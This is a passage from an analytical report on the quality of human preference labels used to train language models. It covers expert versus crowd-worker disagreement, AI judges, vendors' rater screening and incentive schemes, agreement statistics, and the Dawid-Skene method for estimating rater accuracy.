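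Specialists take shortcuts too. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten domain experts tried out a system that answers scholarly questions. When it supplied full citations, only one expert deliberately checked whether they were correct, and the others found wrong citations by accident.

None of this work uses current models and specialist raters to repeat the 2023 comparison of cautious and assertive responses. The direction of the effect has held up reasonably well, but nobody knows how large it is now.

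### Experts and crowd workers on the same responses

A more recent dataset, MultiPref, allows a direct comparison of the two groups. Two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each of its 10,461 pairs of responses, which came from six models. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) used the dataset to find out how much the choice of raters matters.

Each group had only two raters, so a disagreement left no majority. Jha therefore concentrated on the 2,885 pairs where the two crowd workers agreed with each other and the two experts did too. The two groups gave different labels on 23.6 percent of these pairs, counting ties as a label, and named opposite winners on 9.2 percent. When Jha included all the pairs and tried different rules for settling disagreements, the share with opposite winners ranged from 2.5 to 29.8 percent. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1 percent of pairs, so many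 labels depended on the rule, which is why the range is so wide.

The 9.2 percent may not be the share of items that non-specialists get wrong, because random error alone could produce a similar figure. Suppose every rater, expert or crowd worker, independently chose the better response 65 percent of the time, the worse one 15 percent of the time and a tie 20 percent of the time. Two raters would then disagree on 51.5 percent of pairs. Where both groups were unanimous, they would give different labels on 23.2 percent of pairs and name opposite winners on 8.1 percent. All three results are close to Jha's figures, even though the two groups in this example don't differ in expertise or taste.

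Real items differ in difficulty, so this doesn't prove that the two groups are alike. Jha could test this by regrouping the four raters of each pair into two mixed teams, each with one expert and one crowd worker. If the mixed teams picked opposite winners much less often than 9.2 percent of the time, that would show that the groups differ.

Jha's second dataset is another reason for caution. On MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, the benchmark's creators and recruited experts picked opposite winners in 8.5 percent of 246 comparable cases. Both groups should be competent judges, yet they reversed each other almost as often as experts and crowd workers did.

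### Why the ranking of models survived

Despite these differences, the experts' labels and the crowd's labels ranked the six models in the same order. The same happened on MT-Bench, which also covered six models. On MultiPref, the order held under four of the five ways of handling disagreements. The fifth, a hypothetical rule that Jha had not used for the ranking, changed the rank of four models. Jha attributes this to raters in this dataset choosing the second response 1.78 times as often as the first.

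A stable ranking of six models is weak evidence that the choice of raters doesn't matter. Switching from experts to the crowd changed the models' win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 percentage points. Two neighboring models were only 0.8 points apart and had a 38 percent chance of trading places. Jha estimates that switching rater groups would change at least one model's rank 28 percent of the time in a ranking of six, 86 percent of the time in a ranking of ten, and almost always in a ranking of twenty. These estimates assume the extra models are spread evenly over the same range of win rates. Models in real rankings are often closer together, which would make changes more likely.

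The size of the shifts is also weak evidence that the groups differ by more than chance. The shifts have a standard deviation of 1.9 points, whereas chance alone would produce a roughly estimated 1 point. The evidence is weak because it comes from only six models.

Jha conjectures that reward models inherit the disagreement because they learn from individual labels instead of averages, but did not train or test one. Whether reward models inherit it depends on how much of the disagreement is shared error.

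### AI judges side with the crowd

Jha also used three AI models, two from Alibaba's Qwen3.6 family and one Gemma 4 model from Google, to judge a sample of the MultiPref pairs. All three models' judgments matched the crowd's more often than the experts', by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points.

These figures cover only the pairs where a judge made the same choice after the two responses swapped places. The judges reversed their choice on 24 to 45 percent of pairs. When Jha counted all the pairs, the gaps shrank to between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and for two of the judges the agreement gap was no longer clearly different from zero. An earlier run of one judge on half as many pairs also showed no clear effect. The judges probably do lean toward the crowd, but only slightly.

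Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap between AI judges and specialists in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*. An AI judge agreed with ten dietitians on 68 percent of overall preferences about diet advice, and with ten clinical psychologists on 64 percent of overall preferences about mental health. Wu and Aji mention another study in which AI judges and crowd workers agreed about 80 percent of the time after the researchers removed ties and inconsistent labels. The two studies used different questions, so their figures are only loosely comparable.

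Surface cues could explain why AI judges lean toward the crowd's judgments. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) reports that AI judges of scientific ideas respond to writing style even when the content stays fixed. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, an AI judge preferred the story from the newer kind of model in 59 of 60 pairs, while human readers were close to evenly split. The AI judge's engagement scores also fell as sentences got longer (correlation −0.70).

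But AI judges don't always miss the errors that the crowd misses. In Wu and Aji's experiment, GPT-4 rated long correct answers 621 points above long answers with major errors, while the crowd rated them 66 points above. Jha suggests instead that developers may have trained the judges on crowd workers' preferences, which would make the judges agree with the crowd regardless of why the crowd held those preferences. Jha could not test this because the developers haven't disclosed where their training labels came from.

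### Different tastes

A real difference between experts' and crowd workers' labels need not come from mistakes. A doctor may prefer a brief answer because they already know the background, while a patient may want it explained. If patients will use the model, a lay rater's preference for the longer answer is a reasonable label.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer the best evidence for this rival explanation in *Diverging Preferences*. They looked at pairs from MultiPref and a similar dataset, HelpSteer2, where raters had clearly disagreed. Three of the researchers examined 50 such pairs from each dataset and recorded the likely causes of the disagreement, often more than one per pair.

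| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

They conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than raters' mistakes. Their finding on length counts somewhat against the surface-cue hypothesis. Raters as a group tend to favor longer responses, but individuals often disagree about how long a response should be. To the extent that they disagree, their preferences cancel out as random errors do.

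However, this method can't detect the errors that matter most here. If all four raters fall for the confident response about warfarin, they agree, and the pair never enters a sample of disagreements. The researchers could also miss an error when they recorded the cause of a disagreement, and mistake it for a matter of style. The true shares involving errors may therefore be higher than 14 and 24 percent.

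Asking raters only about accuracy is a better way to separate their preferences from their errors. Wu and Aji did this in a second round, with separate questions about accuracy, helpfulness and language. On accuracy, the crowd gave short correct answers 963 points and short answers with major errors 955. It gave long correct answers 1056, which suggests that raters took length as a sign of accuracy. A preference for detail can't explain why raters failed to penalize false statements when asked about accuracy. Nor can it explain why Hosking and colleagues' crowd missed factual errors in assertive responses.

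Still, taste and error are hard to separate completely, because a rater's taste can cause errors. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters a response that a model had written for a different request. The raters rightly marked it down for relevance, but they also reported more factual errors in it, although answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false. They seem to have formed an overall impression first and let it influence their judgment of the facts. In the same way, a rater who likes long, warm answers could come to believe they are accurate.

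### Labels with no preference behind them

Some labels may come from raters who have no opinion at all, rather than from taste or a mistaken belief. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is common. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answer questions they have never thought about, and answer differently when asked again. In one dataset, a rater scored the same exchange at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions, though it was only a user saying hello and a chatbot offering to help.

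Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent raters' answers leaned in one direction, rather than cancelling out as random errors would, in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a request to a chatbot is. The more inconsistent half of the raters gave harm scores an average of 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. Filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6 percent of requests.

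The 18.6 percent figure may overstate the effect of filtering. The appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters per request. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the consistent half flipped the verdict on 17 requests, and drawing only from the inconsistent half flipped it on 11. If the 18.6 percent counts both groups of flips, the dataset has about 150 requests, and filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the verdict on only about 11 percent of them.

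Their measure of inconsistency is also questionable. It captures how much a person's scores vary among requests on the same theme, such as self-harm, relative to that person's scores in general. But requests on one theme can differ greatly in danger, so a careful rater who gives a prevention question 10 and a request for instructions 95 will look inconsistent, while someone who gives every request on the theme 90 will look reliable. The raters who seemed lenient and unstable may include some of the more discerning raters.

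The study didn't compare specialists with non-specialists, so it can't show that a lack of expertise causes the leaning. But it weakens the assumption that labels from people without a firm view are harmless noise.

### What questions with known answers would show

An experiment with verifiable answers could distinguish between these explanations. Each pair would contain one correct response and one with a planted error. The correct response would be more polished in half of the pairs, and the wrong one in the other half. Specialists, out-of-field raters and laypeople would say which response they preferred and, separately, which they thought was correct.

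The table gives invented error rates for the second question. Both groups of raters are wrong 30 percent of the time on average.

| Raters | Polish favors the wrong response | Polish favors the right response | Wrong after a majority vote of 25, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make only random errors | 30% | 30% | less than 2% |
| Rely partly on polish | 50% | 10% | 25% |

If specialists and non-specialists differ only in taste, they will prefer different responses but identify the correct one equally often. If non-specialists lack knowledge and guess at random, they will make more errors than specialists, but those errors won't depend on how polished the responses are. Under the surface-cue hypothesis, their extra errors will fall mainly on pairs where the wrong response is more polished. Randomly assigning tight deadlines to some raters would also show whether haste pushes specialists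 toward the same errors.

Writing the wrong responses is the difficult part. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) describes how to have a language model write five versions of an answer, each at a different level of factual quality. In a blind comparison on 20 questions, evaluators found the model's versions about as good as a human expert's, though the statistical support was borderline. The paper also cites earlier work in which the errors a model planted differed systematically from those people planted. Planted errors may differ just as much from the ones models make unprompted, so the experiment should include some real mistakes that specialists have already caught.

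Medical images provide a partial test because researchers have trusted answers for them. In Duggan and colleagues' lung ultrasound study, voting should have removed most errors on the subtler abnormalities if the errors were independent and each user was right more often than not. It didn't, and the crowd tended to call the clips normal. The Mechanical Turk workers who graded retinal photographs tended to err in the opposite direction, raising many false alarms. The direction of non-specialists' shared errors can therefore vary by task, so a vendor would have to measure it separately for each kind of item.

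## How labs and vendors check who is qualified to rate what

Vendors would rather keep unqualified raters away from expert items than measure their errors afterward. New raters usually go through a credential and identity check, then an interview or a test. Once they start work, the vendor may compare their labels with trusted answers and with other raters' labels, time them, monitor their screens, and have other contractors review their submissions. These checks all measure things that tend to accompany expertise rather than expertise itself, so an unqualified rater can often pass them, in many cases without cheating.

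### Credentials and identity

Vendors advertise their raters largely by credential. Scale AI describes its finance experts as investment bankers, portfolio managers and compliance officers, names employers such as Goldman Sachs and Blackstone, and lists ranking model responses among the experts' tasks. A degree or past employer is decent evidence that someone knows a field, but weak evidence of which parts they know. A hospital pharmacist and a pharmacologist who has only worked with mice may look equally qualified to rate the warfarin item.

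*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the better documented datasets with specialist raters, from the chipmaker Nvidia. It contains more than 40,000 comparisons by over 6,400 raters. Raters needed a relevant degree for science and mathematics items, work experience as software engineers for code, and fluency in the language for items in other languages. Requirements were lower for the remaining 46 percent of items, which were classed as general. A question about tenancy law would presumably count as general, although it takes a lawyer to judge the answer.

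Credentials also matter only if the people who hold them do the rating. Futurism describes internal documents, obtained by the magazine Inc., about a Scale AI program that was meant to provide Google with experts in relevant fields. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded the program with gibberish, false information and text written by GPT. *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership* (2025) reports that an investigation by the outlet Africa Uncensored found thousands of highly qualified recruits sat idle for months while others did the work for minimal wages.

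Identity checks are meant to prevent one person from working under another's name. To join Outlier, a rater supplies an ID, tax information and a local phone number. These show who opened the account, but someone else may use it. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* found Facebook and WhatsApp groups that traded verified accounts. One man in Kenya offered a team for "Maths, physics, chemistry" accounts and complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his. Another said he worked on a Canadian's account for half the pay.

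Such claims are hard to verify, and one seller took $100 from the reporters without delivering an account. If Outlier assigns tasks by the account holder's qualifications, it is matching those tasks to the wrong person, though some of the hidden workers may be good mathematicians who want Western wages. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it investigates suspicious accounts. It did not directly answer whether it can be certain that the person who signed up is the one doing the work.

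### Interviews and entry tests

Mercor interviews applicants with an AI system. 凤凰网 describes how Katya, the content marketer, turned on a webcam and talked to "Melvin", a faceless male voice that asked specific questions about her résumé. Contrary Research describes the tool Mercor originally built for recruiting developers as a 20-minute structured video assessment.

An interview like this tests whether applicants can talk convincingly about the work on their résumés, which is harder to fake than a résumé. But it happens before anyone knows which items the applicant will rate. A tax lawyer can pass by answering tax law questions honestly and well, then receive the warfarin item a month later.

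Entry tests come closer to the actual work, although they often measure something other than subject knowledge. The fullest public account is in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. To screen candidates, it compared their judgments of sensitive text and their rankings of model responses with those of its researchers, scored the answers they wrote to delicate prompts, and asked which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable judging for sensitive speech. The cutoffs were flexible, at around 75 percent agreement with the researchers and 6 out of 7 for the written answers.

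None of the four tests covered medicine, law or any other specialist subject, so passing them did not show that someone could tell a safe dose from a dangerous one. Leaving those subjects out was reasonable at the time, because OpenAI was mainly looking for people who could recognize harmful or offensive text.

Anthropic selected its early raters by how well they wrote and did not filter them by the quality of their labels. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), its researchers guessed that people who wrote well and had more interesting conversations with the model would also judge its responses better. They identified roughly 20 prolific workers who had produced about 80 percent of the data, read samples of their conversations and kept working with the best.

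Good writers are not necessarily good fact checkers. Anthropic told its workers to reward only honest responses but did not expect them to check facts extensively. The workers often preferred responses with links that didn't work. They would probably also have missed a wrong drug dose, which takes expertise to catch, unlike a broken link.

A vendor can add a subject test, such as twenty questions on drug interactions, but applicants who take it at home can ask a chatbot for the answers. Mercor has moved away from some hiring assignments because AI can complete them with little effort, according to SocialTalent. A supervised test avoids this problem but costs more, and it still measures knowledge only of the topics it includes.

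### Asking raters what they know

Self-report is the cheapest way to match raters with items, because the vendor only has to ask people what they can judge. OpenAI's question about sensitive speech was one version, and letting raters choose their tasks is another. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, September 2026) described a project where hundreds of OpenAI contractors pick tasks from a dashboard. They read a real ChatGPT user's prompt, summarize what the user wants, then rate and critique several responses. They see the prompt only after picking the task, so choosing helps them stay within their field only if the dashboard shows the topic in advance.

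Self-report can reveal expertise that credentials don't record. A nurse may have spent years on an anticoagulation ward, and a lawyer who takes warfarin may know the drug in detail. But raters who want more work have a reason to exaggerate, and others overestimate what they know. Letting raters skip items is a more precise form of self-report because they decide after reading the item, but pay per task discourages skipping.

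### Gold items and the price of a wrong answer

Out-of-field raters can pass gold items by luck or by looking up the answers. Vendors can use gold items only if they control which questions raters see. Cai and Li (2025) point out in *Users as Annotators* that AI companies can't use gold items when ordinary users pick between two responses to their own questions. Cai and Li consider users the best judges of those responses, which is plausible for a programmer asking about their own code. But someone who asks whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin probably doesn't know the answer.

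Gold items can also give raters a reason to skip items they are unsure about. *Double or Nothing* (Shah and Zhou, 2014) proposes paying a bonus that depends on hidden gold items. The vendor chooses a threshold T, the confidence a rater should have before answering. The bonus starts small. Each correct answer to a gold item multiplies it by 1/T, a skip leaves it unchanged, and one wrong answer reduces it to zero.

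Suppose a rater has built up a bonus B and is confident to degree p in their answer to the next gold item. The expected bonus is then:

Answer: p × B/T + (1 − p) × 0 = B × p/T

Skip: B

Answering pays more when p is greater than T. Raters don't know which items are gold, so the same reasoning applies to every item. It also holds with several gold items if the rater's chances of being right on them are independent, because the final bonus is a product and each answer changes only one factor.

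In Shah and Zhou's example, T is one half, so the bonus starts at 10 cents and doubles for each of three gold items answered correctly, up to 80 cents. That threshold would be useless for preference labels, because a rater choosing between two responses can always be at least 50 percent confident in one of them and would never gain by skipping.

A threshold of 0.8 suits the warfarin item better. With three gold items and a maximum bonus of $10, the bonus starts at $5.12, and each correct answer raises it by 25 percent. Answering raises the expected bonus by 19 percent for a pharmacist who is 95 percent sure but lowers it by 31 percent for a tax lawyer who is 55 percent sure, so the lawyer does better to skip.

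The rule also discourages guessing. Someone who guesses on all three gold items has a one in eight chance of earning the $10, or $1.25 on average. If the vendor instead paid a third of the maximum for each correct answer, the same guesser would average $5. A drawback is that a rater who skips everything keeps the initial $5.12. Using more gold items fixes this, because the starting bonus is the maximum multiplied by T once for each gold item. With twenty gold items, it would be about 12 cents.

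Shah and Zhou prove that theirs is the only rule that gives raters the right incentive to answer or skip while also paying the minimum to someone who gets every attempted gold item wrong. They tested it on Mechanical Turk with nine tasks, such as labeling images and transcribing speech. For each task, 35 workers got a fixed payment per correct answer with no skip option, 35 used the new rule, and 35 used a version in which they also stated how confident they were. Workers who could skip and were paid under the new rule made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted than those on fixed payment, at a similar or lower cost. After a majority vote, their error rates were often half as high or less.

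The experiment introduced the skip option and the payment rule together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Shah and Zhou call it preliminary because people who spend only a few minutes with an unfamiliar rule may not respond as the theory predicts. The rule also requires questions with one correct answer and raters who can judge their own confidence. If response B's warm tone makes the lawyer 90 percent sure of the wrong answer, the rule encourages the lawyer to answer rather than skip.

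Banning skips, as Google did for some of its raters in December 2024, removes the choice the bonus rule depends on. Suppose a rater is right on 95 percent of 60 items in their field and 55 percent of 40 items outside it, and knows which are which. With a threshold of 0.8, they answer only the 60 and make about 3 errors. If they have to answer all 100, they make about 21 errors. Their labels also don't show which 40 items they were unsure about, so the vendor loses a useful sign of which questions need an expert. If the vendor kept the bonus rule, it would also penalize raters for errors on items it chose to give them outside their field.

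### What agreement rates measure

Developers often treat agreement as a sign of a rater's quality. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of training from human feedback, lists agreement between raters and agreement with experts as the two standard screening criteria. The "experts" have often been the AI researchers. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI's researchers gave Scale AI written instructions and about 100 comparisons they had made. Agreement was low, which made it harder for Scale AI to control quality.

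The table gives rates from three later projects. *Safe RLHF* (2023) compared one overall question with separate questions about helpfulness and safety.

| Project | Who agreed with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Screened raters with each other | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT | Unscreened raters with each other | 77.3% |
| Anthropic's assistant | Researchers with crowd workers | about 63% |
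| *Safe RLHF*, overall preference | Crowd workers with each other | 61.7% |
| *Safe RLHF*, helpfulness only | Crowd workers with each other | 69.0% |
| *Safe RLHF*, safety only | Crowd workers with each other | 66.5% |

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites the 63 and 72.6 percent agreement rates together as evidence of incorrect and ambiguous labels. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first measures how often crowd workers agreed with researchers, the second measures how often raters agreed with each other, and the questions and responses differed. Anthropic's researchers called their 63 percent poor compared with similar work.

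Both figures measure agreement, not accuracy. If OpenAI's raters were all equally accurate and made independent mistakes on two-way choices, 72.6 percent agreement would mean that each was right about 84 percent of the time. On the same assumptions, Anthropic's 63 percent agreement would mean that researchers and crowd workers were both right about 76 percent of the time. If the researchers were instead right 90 percent of the time, the crowd workers would be right only 66 percent of the time. None of these estimates would hold if raters tended to make the same mistakes.

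OpenAI's unscreened raters agreed with each other more than its screened raters did. A buyer who looked only at agreement would therefore have preferred the unscreened group. But that group produced none of the training data, so it may have rated easier responses, and the screening could still have improved accuracy or sensitivity to harmful text.

An out-of-field rater can do well on this check by making the same mistakes as the researchers they are compared with. If the researchers know no pharmacology and wrongly prefer response B, a tax lawyer who agrees with them scores well, and a pharmacist who picks A loses marks.

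Nvidia's HelpSteer3 dataset has much higher agreement, with a kappa of 0.89, weighted so that large disagreements count more. Three to five raters scored each pair from −3 (first response much better) to 3 (second much better), with no zero. Nvidia then kept the three scores closest to each other and discarded any item where those three were more than two points apart. Wang, Zeng and colleagues attribute the high agreement partly to this filtering and partly to strict recruitment and quality control.

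Filtering alone could produce a figure that high. If five raters picked scores at random, at least three would always land on the same side of zero, within two points of each other. The filter would keep every item, and the remaining scores would have a kappa of about 0.89. With three random raters, it would discard 72 percent of items, and kappa among the rest would be 0.83. Nvidia's raters were not picking at random, since reward models trained on their labels did well on independent tests. But the kappa is almost no evidence of how qualified they were. It was nearly the same for items that required a science degree (0.894) as for general ones (0.896).

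A filter of this kind can remove expert ratings. If four raters without medical training prefer the friendly response and one pharmacist strongly prefers the safe one, the pharmacist's score is the outlier. Nvidia reduced this risk by setting entry requirements, but a vendor that applied the same filter to a group that mixed experts and non-experts would discard the most valuable label.

### What developers no longer publish

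OpenAI and Anthropic published their screening methods and agreement rates in 2022. Neither has given comparable detail about its current flagship models, such as how many raters worked on them, how it tested the raters' knowledge or whether medical questions went to doctors. Nvidia did publish an account of this kind, to accompany a public dataset. Much of what outsiders know about current practice comes from leaked documents and from contractors, who often know little themselves. Managers at Mercor, for example, referred to the AI developer only as "the client".

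Academic research is more open, though it has gaps in the same places. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, June 2026) surveys 2,667 labeling tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology, using details extracted by a language model.

| Detail | Share of tasks where papers reported it |
|---|---|
| How they recruited raters | 90.4% |
| Raters' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items | 86.0% |
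| Labeling guidelines | 34.1% |
| Raters' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Raters' training | 18.7% |

A paper can state that its raters were experts without explaining how anyone checked. Studies that used people to evaluate models reported less than studies that created datasets, especially about recruitment, pay, training and quality control. The true reporting rates may be lower, because Kunilovskaya and colleagues searched for papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned human labeling. The language model also made mistakes, though it matched the researchers' agreed answers about as well as individual researchers matched each other. When a paper leaves out how raters were checked, readers can't tell whether anyone checked them.

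### Timers, screen monitoring and chatbots

Vendors use data on how long raters spend on each item mainly to find people who are too slow. Rebecca Jackson-Artis, a writer who joined GlobalLogic in 2024, first heard that quality mattered more than quantity. According to Bansal (2025), in *How thousands of ‘overworked, underpaid’ humans train Google’s AI to seem smart*, team leaders soon criticized Jackson-Artis for taking too long, and a supervisor later said to "just get the numbers done". Checking for slowness does not catch raters who work outside their field and guess at a normal pace.

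Unusual speed can also count against a rater, because it may mean that a chatbot did the work. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), published by 404 Media in September, reported that companies supplying raters to OpenAI had dismissed several contractors for using AI to do their work. One contractor said it happened "all the time". Another admitted to using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. The number of dismissals doesn't show how common AI use is, because it excludes raters who weren't caught.

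Internal rules seen by Cox forbid reviewers from using AI detectors such as GPTZero because the tools are "not reliable". Reviewers also may not use AI themselves, even for translation or grammar, and may not tell raters what made them suspicious. They are supposed to look for an overall pattern, which can include repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very quick work.

Looking at the whole pattern is sensible because speed alone is poor evidence. A pharmacist may need ten seconds for an item that takes a tax lawyer ten minutes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 raters use chatbots, and 60 of them are unusually fast, as are 10 percent of the 900 honest raters. A speed alarm would flag 150 people, 90 of them honest.

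Mercor, which employed two of the contractors who spoke to Cox, said its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects. It said it invests heavily in detecting misuse and immediately removes confirmed violators. Mercor's monitoring software, which Ben's Bites identifies as Insightful, may detect a chatbot running in another window, but it can't detect one on the rater's phone.

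A chatbot can help an out-of-field rater pass nearly every other check. It can answer the entry test and many of the gold items. It can also use a specialist's vocabulary to write the short justification that projects such as HelpSteer3 require. Without a chatbot, a tax lawyer explaining why ibuprofen is safe might reveal that they had never heard of the relevant drug interaction.

A rater who copies an AI's judgments can look better than honest colleagues. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well AI assistants support people's control over their own decisions, 468 crowd workers scored 900 responses. OpenAI's o3 model matched the workers' average score more closely than individual workers matched the average of the others (0.58 compared with 0.32 on a chance-corrected scale). When the researchers inspected disagreements, they usually sided with the model. They suspected the workers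 lacked knowledge or time, but couldn't tell which.

The copied label may well be right, and could be better than the lawyer's own, because a current chatbot can probably answer questions about warfarin and ibuprofen. But the developer is paying for a judgment independent of the model's. Raters who copy from similar models will tend to approve the mistakes those models share, and their agreement with each other will make these labels look reliable. The vendor will also keep believing that the lawyer can judge medical questions, and send the lawyer more of them.

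### Review by other contractors

Mercor passed the prompts, ideal answers and rubrics from Katya's first project to other workers to check. A reviewer with the right knowledge can catch errors that every earlier check missed. But the vendor has to find that reviewer among the same scarce specialists, and a second tax lawyer won't improve much on the first one's work. One business specialist at Outlier found that a reviewer from outside the field can lower the score of a rater within it.

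GlobalLogic gives the same item to more than one rater and holds a meeting if their ratings differ. A rater told Bansal that "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers". This is one person's account, and GlobalLogic declined to comment. The sociologist Antonio Casilli told Bansal that people with more cultural capital or stronger motivation often sway such decisions. Discussion did greatly improve the retina specialists' grades, but they all knew the subject and could point to the evidence in the photograph.

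Forcing raters to agree also hides which labels are doubtful. Suppose two raters each choose the better response 80 percent of the time, with independent errors. They will agree on 68 percent of items, and on those they will be right 94 percent of the time. On the other 32 percent, each rater is equally likely to be right, so those are the items to send to a specialist. If the more forceful rater wins every dispute, the vendor sees agreement on every item, but only 80 percent of the labels are right, and the vendor can't tell which items were disputed.

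The damage is worse if only one of the two raters knows the subject. When a pharmacist who is right 95 percent of the time disagrees with someone misled by response B's tone, the pharmacist is almost always right. They may still agree on the other person's rating if the more confident rater tends to prevail in the meeting, particularly if the pharmacist has a quota to meet. GlobalLogic could limit the damage by keeping both original ratings alongside the agreed one, so that the pharmacist's objection stays in the data.

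## Estimating a rater's expertise from the labels alone

Vendors usually judge a rater's expertise using something besides the labels, such as a degree, a gold item or a reviewer's opinion. A vendor that keeps every rater's original labels can also look for patterns in who agrees with whom. But the problem is circular, because the vendor needs the right answers to identify reliable raters and needs to know which raters are reliable to work out the right answers.

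One shortcut is to score raters by how often they agree with the majority. *Optimizing Resources for On-the-Fly Label Estimation with Multiple Unknown Medical Experts* (2025) describes an earlier method that uses this score to decide how much to trust each expert. This approach depends on the majority being right, which is doubtful for specialist questions when most raters come from other fields.

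### The Dawid-Skene algorithm

The standard solution comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They were concerned with errors in patient records, where the patient's true response may be unavailable. Their algorithm starts with a rough guess and improves it in rounds:

1. For each item, take the majority's answer as a first guess at the right label.
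2. Treat the guesses as correct and count how often each rater departs from them. The counts give each rater an error table.
3. Use the error tables to recalculate how probable each answer is for each item, so that raters with fewer errors count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

An error table has a row for each possible right answer, showing how often the rater gives each label when that answer is right. For example, a rater might pick the left-hand response 95 percent of the time when it is better and 35 percent of the time when it is worse. A single accuracy figure would hide this lean to the left. A vendor could check for a lean toward length the same way, by sorting each pair into longer and shorter instead of left and right, but the table would reveal it only if most other raters didn't share it.

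In step 3, the algorithm computes how likely the recorded labels would be if each possible answer were right. When each rater is equally accurate whichever of the two answers is right, this amounts to a weighted vote. A rater with accuracy p has a weight equal to the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero for someone who guesses at random and rises steeply as p approaches 100 percent.

Dawid and Skene called the procedure "slow but sure". Each round makes the recorded labels at least as probable as before, so it converges, though not always to the best solution.

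### One pharmacist and four weaker raters

Suppose a pharmacist who is right 90 percent of the time and four out-of-field raters who are each right 60 percent of the time label the same pairs, with independent errors. The pharmacist's weight is ln(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.20, and each of the others' is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. The four have a combined weight of only 1.62, so the pharmacist outvotes them even when all four choose the other label, and is right in 64 percent of those cases. A plain majority vote would side with the four in those cases, and over many items it is right 79 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for the weighted vote.

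The vendor doesn't know any of these accuracies at the start. Measured against the majority's answers, the pharmacist appears to be right 79 percent of the time and each of the others 70 percent. The estimates slowly move apart in later rounds and, given a very large number of items, come within a percentage point of the true 90 and 60 percent after about a hundred rounds.

This is possible because the pharmacist agrees with each of the other raters on 58 percent of items, while any two of the others agree on only 52 percent. When errors are independent and the two answers are equally common, the agreement between raters with accuracies p and q follows a simple rule:

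2 × agreement − 1 = (2p − 1) × (2q − 1)

Estimating raters' accuracies from their agreement rates takes at least three raters, because three pairwise rates are just enough to solve for three accuracies. With two raters, there is only one agreement rate, and many combinations of accuracies fit it.

Now suppose the four out-of-field raters all believe that over-the-counter painkillers are safe to take with any other drug. This belief makes all four choose the wrong response on 30 percent of the items. On the rest they make independent errors and are right about 86 percent of the time, so each is still right 60 percent of the time overall. The pharmacist is as accurate as before.

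| Errors of the four | Rater | True accuracy | Match with the majority | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Pharmacist | 90% | 79% | 90% |
| Independent | Each of the four | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| Partly shared | Pharmacist | 90% | 66% | 64% |
| Partly shared | Each of the four | 60% | 90% | 90% |

The algorithm almost exactly swaps the accuracy of the pharmacist and the other four raters. When all four disagree with the pharmacist, it estimates a probability above 99.9 percent that they are right, but the pharmacist is right in 88 percent of those cases. Its final labels are right 69 percent of the time, no better than a majority vote. A vendor that used the estimates to set bonuses or decide whom to keep would penalize the one rater who knew the subject.

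More items would not help, because they would only make the wrong estimates more precise.

### When expertise depends on the item

Even without shared errors, a single score describes a specialist poorly. Suppose a cardiologist is right on 95 percent of questions about hearts and 55 percent of questions about contract law, and a lawyer has the opposite profile. If the two subjects are equally common, both raters are right 75 percent of the time overall and get the same weight. When they disagree about a heart drug, the algorithm treats their labels as tied, although the cardiologist is right in 94 percent of those disagreements. Taking the subject into account would raise the accuracy of their combined labels from 75 to 95 percent.

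Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, took a first step by letting images differ in difficulty. In their model, the chance of a correct label is:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × b))

Here, a is the rater's ability and b is how easy the image is. With an ability of 2, a rater is right 88 percent of the time when b is 1 and 60 percent of the time when b is 0.2. An error on a hard image therefore counts less against a rater than an error on an easy one. The formula has the same form as Bradley-Terry, with the ease of the image in place of the reward gap.

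However, this model makes the rater with more ability more accurate on every item, so it can't describe the cardiologist and the lawyer. Modeling difficulty may also matter less than modeling ability. *An Active Learning Approach for Jointly Estimating Worker Performance and Annotation Reliability* (2014), which used Whitehill and colleagues' data and tested both simulated and real workers, found that better estimates of ability helped predict the right labels more than better estimates of difficulty did.

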